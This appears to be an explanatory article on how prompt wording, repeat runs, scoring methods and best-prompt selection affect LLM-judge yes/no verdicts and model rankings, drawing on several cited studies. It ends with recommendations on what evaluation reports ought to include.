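> q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁) = average disagreement between runs of the same prompt + (q₁ − q₂)²

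Suppose a model answers yes with probability q₁ = 0.8 under one prompt and q₂ = 0.6 under another. Two runs of the first prompt disagree 32% of the time and two runs of the second 48%, an average of 40%. A run of the first prompt and a run of the second disagree 44% of the time. An evaluator who ran each prompt only once might attribute all 44 points to the wording, although 40 of them would have appeared without any change of wording.

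In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured both kinds of instability on a related task, choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each judged 29 pairs of replies 50 times. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the judge's majority verdict, but the rate varied widely between pairs. Each judge went against its majority in more than 20% of runs on eight pairs, and never changed its verdict on eight or ten others, depending on the judge.

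The 13.6% understates how often two runs differ. A judge that departs from its majority verdict in 20% of runs gives different answers in 32% of pairs of runs. Not all of the instability is random. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the replies between runs, so a preference for the first reply would also change the verdict. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness, lowered the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the rest to technical variation in OpenAI's service, but position bias could also explain it if the replies were still being shuffled.

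For ten of the pairs, Yagubyan also tried a second prompt template, with 20 runs per judge and template. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and pair. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 49%. Some of the changes may be chance, since a judge that is almost evenly split can give different majorities in two sets of 20 runs. The second template was also more than a paraphrase, because it added step-by-step instructions. The replies in each pair were nearly equal in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so yes/no verdicts on clear-cut items should be more stable.

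A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and it took a majority vote of 11 runs to raise this to 95%. For the less stable half of the pairs, 15 runs reached only 90%. Adding runs makes the result more likely to match the judge's usual answer, but that answer may still be wrong.

### Sixty judges and 600 answers

Vaugrante and Hagendorff provide the best evidence on how design choices affect binary judgements by current models. They combined ten reasoning models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort into 60 judge designs. Every design graded the same 600 answers, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many fields. Accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3% and averaged 96.5%.

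The prompt had a much larger effect on the kind of error. Each row below covers 12,000 verdicts, and the last two columns follow from the published error counts and leniency:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Leniency (share of errors that accept a wrong answer) | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 96.6% | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Short, with 4 examples | 96.8% | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
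| Long, with 14 examples | 96.0% | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

The long prompt cut leniency mainly by making the judges reject three times as many right answers, and partly by making them accept fewer wrong ones. Some of those rejections may not be mistakes, because the long prompt may have changed the definition of "correct". Under the long prompt, a judge must check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and mark the whole response false if it contains a critical error. A judge that follows this rule will reject a right answer with faulty reasoning, and the study will count that rejection as an error if most of the other judges looked only at the final answer.

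The prompt also changed the models' ranking. Of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most accurate with the minimal prompt (98.1%) but ninth with the long one (93.7%). GPT-5.6 Terra fell from third place to last. DeepSeek accepted a similar number of wrong answers with both prompts (19 and 22 out of 1,200 verdicts), but its rejections of right answers rose from 4 to 54. An evaluator who tried only the long prompt would conclude that DeepSeek is a poor grader, when it may just have applied the stricter rule more literally than the other models did.

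Models with the same accuracy also made different errors. Averaged over the prompts, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 were both right about 96% of the time, but leniency was 44% for DeepSeek and 79% for Claude. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest leniency, 97%. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that it may favour answers from a related model, since another Gemini model wrote all the answers it judged. Testing this would require answers from other developers' models.

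Reasoning effort made no significant difference. Accuracy was 96.5% at medium effort and 96.4% at low effort, and leniency was 69% and 67%. Some individual verdicts did change, as the average switch rates show:

| What differs between the two judges | All 600 answers | The 47 ambiguous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | 2.0% | 13.5% |
| Prompt | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Model | 4.1% | 36.5% |

The study reports no repeat runs of the same design, so the switch rates include an unknown amount of random variation. The first row gives a rough upper limit on it, because changing the effort should change at least as many verdicts as rerunning the same judge. If effort has no effect, most of the switching between prompts would have happened without changing the prompt. But random switches should go equally often in both directions, and moving from the minimal to the long prompt turned 2.5% of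 all verdicts from "correct" to "incorrect" and only 0.6% the other way. Differences between models are too large for random variation to explain. However, the 36.5% comes from answers that Vaugrante and Hagendorff classed as ambiguous because the judges disagreed about them, so it is weak evidence about ordinary items.

Much of the ground truth came from the judges' own verdicts. All 60 designs agreed on 429 answers, and at least 90% of them agreed on another 124. The researchers took the majority verdict as correct for these 553 answers and settled only the remaining 47 by hand. A mistake shared by every judge therefore counted as correct, and no design could score below 71.5%. Average accuracy on the 47 answers settled by hand was 64.4%. That figure is too low for the whole set, since these were the answers that divided the judges, but the 96.5% partly measures how well the judges agree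 with one another.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the ten models rate the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521, and compared the ratings with human ratings. They ranked the models under each of twelve combinations of prompt and scale. Five models came first at least once on sentiment, and six on toxicity. GLM-5.3 was first in four of the toxicity rankings and ninth in two others. The standard deviation of a model's rank was typically about 2.2 places, compared with 2.9 if the rankings were random.

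These reorderings are less dramatic than they look, because many of the models were almost equally good. On sentiment, a judge's average rating was typically within 0.07 points of the human average on a 7-point scale, so tiny changes could move a model several places. A comparison should therefore report the gaps between models as well as their ranks. Averaging the ratings of three judges built on different models reduced the deviation from the human average by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity.

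### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

Older studies found much larger effects of the prompt. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the prompt's layout, such as the capital letters in "Passage", the colon after it, or the line breaks. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between a model's best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, was 76 points.

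Some of the typical gap between the best and worst layouts could be chance. If ten layouts each had a true accuracy of 70% and were each tested on a different set of 1,000 items, the best would score about 4.5 points higher than the worst on average. The gap would be smaller if all the layouts were tested on the same items. But chance doesn't explain most of the reversals between models. When one of two LLaMA-2 models (with 13 and 70 billion parameters) led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

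Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording instead, with about 200 paraphrases for each of 25 tasks. In 15 of the tasks, they found two paraphrases under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders. But they tested each paraphrase on only 100 items, and with so many pairs of paraphrases, some extreme disagreements would appear by chance.

Some of the most striking results look like scoring failures. In a smaller test, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right only 4% of the time when asked which of two words was longer, but 70% when the words were in quotation marks. Guessing would give about 50%, so most replies to the first prompt probably contained no answer the scoring program could recognise.

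Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring explains much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The usual method for scoring multiple-choice questions takes the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Scored this way, Gemma 2, a small Google model, had an accuracy on a science exam that ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they had another model compare Gemma's written replies with the right answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

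Rankings also became steadier. Among four small open models, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a set of harder science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so an evaluator who relied on one template could still easily get the order wrong. Better scoring may not account for all of the improvement, because a model that writes a reply can also explain or reason before it answers, which the older method doesn't allow.

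Human checks of the replies also show that overall accuracy can stay steady while results on individual questions change. Hua and colleagues took 50 questions from each of six benchmarks and had people mark one model's replies under all 12 templates. The model was either right every time or wrong every time on 73% of the questions, which they treat as evidence that templates hardly matter. But at least one template changed whether the answer was right on the other 27%, and on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

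### One prompt for all, or each model's best?

Using the same prompt for every model seems fair because everyone gets the same test. Letting each model use its best prompt also seems fair because no model suffers from an unsuitable wording. The two rules can pick different winners, as these invented accuracies show:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
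| Model A | 80% | 78% | 79% | 79% | 79% | 80% |
| Model B | 72% | 86% | 70% | 76% | 76% | 86% |

A wins under three of the four prompts and on average, but B wins if each model uses its best prompt. A company that will put one fixed prompt into its product, and can afford to test many, should choose B. If thousands of users will write their own prompts, A is the safer choice. Mizrahi and colleagues make the same distinction. They recommend the best score for developers of a particular application and the average for developers who are presenting a new model. For a product that has to be both accurate and robust, they propose a combined score:

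> combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

This gives 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.79 for A and 0.86 × 0.90 = 0.77 for B. Real gaps between the best and average scores can be much larger. On a task of finding rhymes, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place with a best score of 74%, but averaged 17% and 15% over all paraphrases.

Testing models with one shared prompt measures how well they perform with that prompt. The results indicate their general ability only if the prompt suits all of them about equally, and Sclar and colleagues found that layouts that worked well for one model often did not work well for another. The same wording may also set different tasks in practice, since one model may reason before it answers while another gives only a verdict. A strong response bias can hide a model's knowledge, as Bhatt and Ivanova found with Llama.

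Scoring each model with its best prompt measures what a user could get from the model with some effort, provided that the evaluator puts the same effort into every model. If a laboratory spends weeks on prompts for its own model but takes a competitor's prompt from an old paper, the difference in scores also reflects the skill and time its staff put into the prompts.

### The luck of the best prompt

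The best score is also too high on average, because it rewards luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 24 prompts, each truly 70% accurate, on separate random samples of 100 items. Their scores will differ by chance:

> standard error of each score = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 4.6 points
> average lead of the highest of 24 scores over 70% ≈ 1.95 × 4.6 ≈ 9 points

The "best" prompt will therefore appear about 79% accurate, although it is no better than the others. With 1,000 items per prompt, the lead would shrink to about 3 points.

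Using the same items for every prompt also helps, because an unusually easy sample then raises all the scores together. Only items on which the prompts give different verdicts can separate them. With separate samples, the results of two prompts that are both 70% accurate are independent, so a result from one and a result from the other differ in correctness 42% of the time. If the prompts share their items and any two of them disagree on only 10%, the lead falls from 9 points to about 9 × √(0.10 / 0.42), or 4 points.

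If the evaluator tries 24 prompts on one model and only one on another, the first model has more chances to get a high score by luck. Using the same number of prompts for each makes the comparison fairer but may not remove the problem, because a model whose verdicts change more from prompt to prompt is more likely to get a lucky score.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and measure its accuracy on another. In the example, the chosen prompt would then score 70% on average. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend this to developers. But when they estimated the best scores of OpenAI models, they narrowed the paraphrases down to ten, tested those on the remaining items and took the highest score, so luck probably raised their estimates somewhat.

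### When the verdicts become data

Errors that hardly affect a model's accuracy can still produce a false finding if they are more common in one group than in another. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether posts from two online communities are equally toxic, and 20% of the posts in each actually are toxic. The judge catches 90% of the toxic posts in both, but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless posts in the first community and 20% in the second, where friendly swearing is more common. It will flag 26% of the first community's posts and 34% of the second's. With 1,000 posts from each, this difference is highly statistically significant, even though it comes entirely from the judge's errors.

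Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and various prompts, producing 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from ground-truth labels. The conclusions were wrong in about 31% of cases for the most capable models and 50% for the smallest. Missed effects were more common than false positives.

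Many of these mistakes occurred when the result was near the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), where a few changed labels can move a result from one side to the other. The error rate there approached 70%. In a statistical analysis of what made errors more likely, the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation, compared with 21% for the task and 8% for the model's labelling accuracy.

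Baumann and colleagues also found that a dishonest researcher, by choosing among the models and a handful of paraphrases of the prompt, could find a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed. Both findings can be true, even though the first seems to suggest that prompts hardly matter. Suppose each of 20 independent combinations of model and prompt has a 10% chance of producing a false positive. A researcher who picks one combination at random then has a 10% chance of getting a false positive, but one who tries them all has an 88% chance of finding at least one. An honest researcher who keeps adjusting the prompt until the results "make sense" runs a similar risk.

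Human labels protected better against false positives than a large number of model labels. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for methods that mixed the two kinds of label without a statistical correction. Corrections lowered the rate, but could add as much as 60 percentage points to the share of real effects that were missed. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

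### What to report

Evaluators testing for dangerous abilities usually want to know the most a model can do, so their guidance favours using each model's best prompt. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for such abilities, advises evaluators to improve their prompts and tools on one set of tasks and then score the model on another. A much higher score on the first set is a warning that they have fitted the prompts too closely to those tasks. Very different scores on repeated runs of the same task are another warning sign.

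In its guidelines, METR separates real limitations from "spurious" failures, such as a refusal or a simple formatting mistake, that a little more work would fix. It lets evaluators repair a spurious failure and run the task again, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success doesn't suit yes-or-no judgements, because a reply without a usable verdict could have been wrong. The evaluator should instead ask again or correct the program that reads the answer. METR wrote the guidelines mainly for long tasks that a model carries out alone, and described them as informed guesses it had not yet tested.

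In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, summarises the checklist it uses for its own tests. The checklist calls for a suitable baseline, a pilot study and precautions to keep test data out of prompt development. It also asks researchers to try every prompting technique that might help, including chain-of-thought, and to report both failures and successes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also tells evaluators to account for prompt sensitivity in its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. More recent guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation, covers elicitation by third-party evaluators.

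This guidance and the experiments suggest that a report on yes/no verdicts should print the full prompts, including any definitions and examples. A phrase such as "we asked the model to grade the answers" could describe either the minimal or the long prompt in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study. The report should also give the exact model version, the temperature, the reasoning setting, and the rule that turns a reply into a verdict. If the evaluators tried other prompts and dropped them, readers need to know how many.

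Evaluators should use several wordings and run each at least twice. They can then report the average and range of accuracy, and how often the verdict switches between repeated runs of the same wording and between different wordings. Without the repeat runs, they can't tell how much of the switching comes from the wording.

Evaluators should report accuracy, the true and false positive rates, and the share of replies that contained no usable verdict. Reporting leniency alone isn't enough, because it can fall when a judge rejects more right answers. If the model gives scores or probabilities, evaluators should set the threshold on separate data. They can then compare models at the same false positive rate, so that a cautious model and a permissive one don't seem to differ in ability just because their thresholds differ.

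They should also swap the answer labels in half of the prompts, and include control questions to check for a general lean towards yes.

An evaluator with 600 labelled items could use 200 to choose prompts and thresholds and keep 400 for the final test. Testing five wordings on those 400 items, with two label assignments and two runs of each, would take 8,000 verdicts per model, which is manageable for short items. An evaluator with a smaller budget would do better to drop some wordings than to drop the repeat runs or the separate test items.

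Even then, 400 items are too few to separate two nearly equal models. Suppose that, in one run, model A gets 30 items right that model B gets wrong, and B gets 20 right that A gets wrong. A leads by 10 items, or 2.5 percentage points, but the standard error of that lead is √50 / 400, or about 1.8 points. The evaluator should report the lead with its margin of error and not declare a winner.
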